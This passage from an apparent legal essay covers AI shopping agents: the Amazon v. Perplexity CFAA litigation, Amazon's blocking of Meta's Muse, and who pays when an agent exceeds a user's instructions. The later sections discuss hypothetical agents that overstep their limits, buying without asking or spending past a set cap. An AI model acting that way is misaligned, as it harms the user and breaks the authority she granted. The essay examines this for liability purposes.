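According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add an identifying line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

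On 9 March 2026, the district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, whether or not the users had given theirs. This view has some intuitive appeal because the computers belong to Amazon, even though the account holds Ana's data. Similarly, a hotel guest's key doesn't entitle her to admit anyone she likes to the building.

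The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. It reached its decision in these steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person.
2. The assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person.
3. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions from them, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.
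4. It is therefore the user who accesses Amazon, and Perplexity probably hasn't broken the CFAA.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with an AI assistant. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court said that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and Ropes & Gray stress that a different design or a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. Perplexity won because the user directed the assistant and her own browser contacted Amazon. Those facts would help a provider less if its agent ran unattended overnight in the provider's data centre, because the provider's computers might contact the shop directly while the user was asleep.

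The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit in 2022. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

If the user is the one who accesses the shop, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. When Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, it told users that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed", according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see people's passwords or payment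 methods.

Amazon objected to Muse on security grounds and also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A shop may have good reasons to keep out software that mishandles passwords, but it also makes money by influencing what people see and buy. Shops that can refuse any agent can protect both interests, and a court can't determine from a user's mandate which one is at stake.

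Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling and argued, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, that it weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents that enter secure systems. The court refused on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's store. If Amazon can prove that they did, it will undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

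At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended case but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

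So far, a user's permission can help protect an agent's provider from a hacking claim when the agent works through the user's browser, but it doesn't oblige the shop to serve the agent. Grocer A could still turn Ana's agent away even if her mandate were valid.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Amazon and Perplexity are arguing over access to Amazon's store. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user's dispute is with the company that provides the agent, and courts haven't settled who should pay.

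Providers can argue that the user chose the tool, gave it her card and wrote a vague instruction. Their terms may also limit what she can claim. The UETA comment that people are responsible for their tools seems to support the providers' argument, as does the Ninth Circuit's view that the user was the one who accessed Amazon.

But even if this argument is right that Ana owes Grocer B €20, she may still have a claim against the provider. Similarly, if a faulty drill damages her neighbour's wall, she may have to pay the neighbour but be able to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Ninth Circuit was also interpreting a hacking statute, and didn't decide who pays for an unwanted purchase.

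Ana could base her own claim on the provider's promises, such as OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent would ask before making purchases. If a provider promised Ana this and its agent then bought €20 of food without asking, she would only need to prove the promise and what the agent did, without relying on a new theory of AI responsibility. She could also argue that the provider was careless if it knew its agent often ignored limits and did nothing to enforce them.

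Ana could make the more ambitious claim that the provider itself is her legal agent. The provider would then owe her loyalty and have to stay within the authority she gave it. It also couldn't take a commission from Grocer B for sending her orders there without her informed consent. Providers have good reason to resist this claim, and may say that they supply software under standard terms and never agreed to act for Ana personally. A court would probably look at how much control she had over the service and what the provider told her it would do on her behalf.

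A recorded limit would make many of these disputes easier to resolve. If Ana allowed €65 and the agent spent €90, the provider could usually have prevented the error more easily than she could, by checking the amount before the order went out, so it makes sense for the provider to bear that loss. If the agent bought €60 of food that she simply didn't like, she accepted that risk when she let it choose. Cases in between will be harder, especially if she asked for one thing and the provider's software drafted a mandate for another.

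Some Comet users have sued Perplexity, alleging that it ignored a privacy setting, although their case concerns data, not purchases. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that the proposed class action, filed on 27 November 2026, accuses the company of collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they switched collection off. No court has tested these claims.

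A user whose agent ignored her spending limit could make the same complaint. But few people will sue over €20 of groceries, and an arbitration clause may keep them from suing together. Banks and providers will therefore probably settle most of these disputes with refunds, long before an appeals court rules on one.
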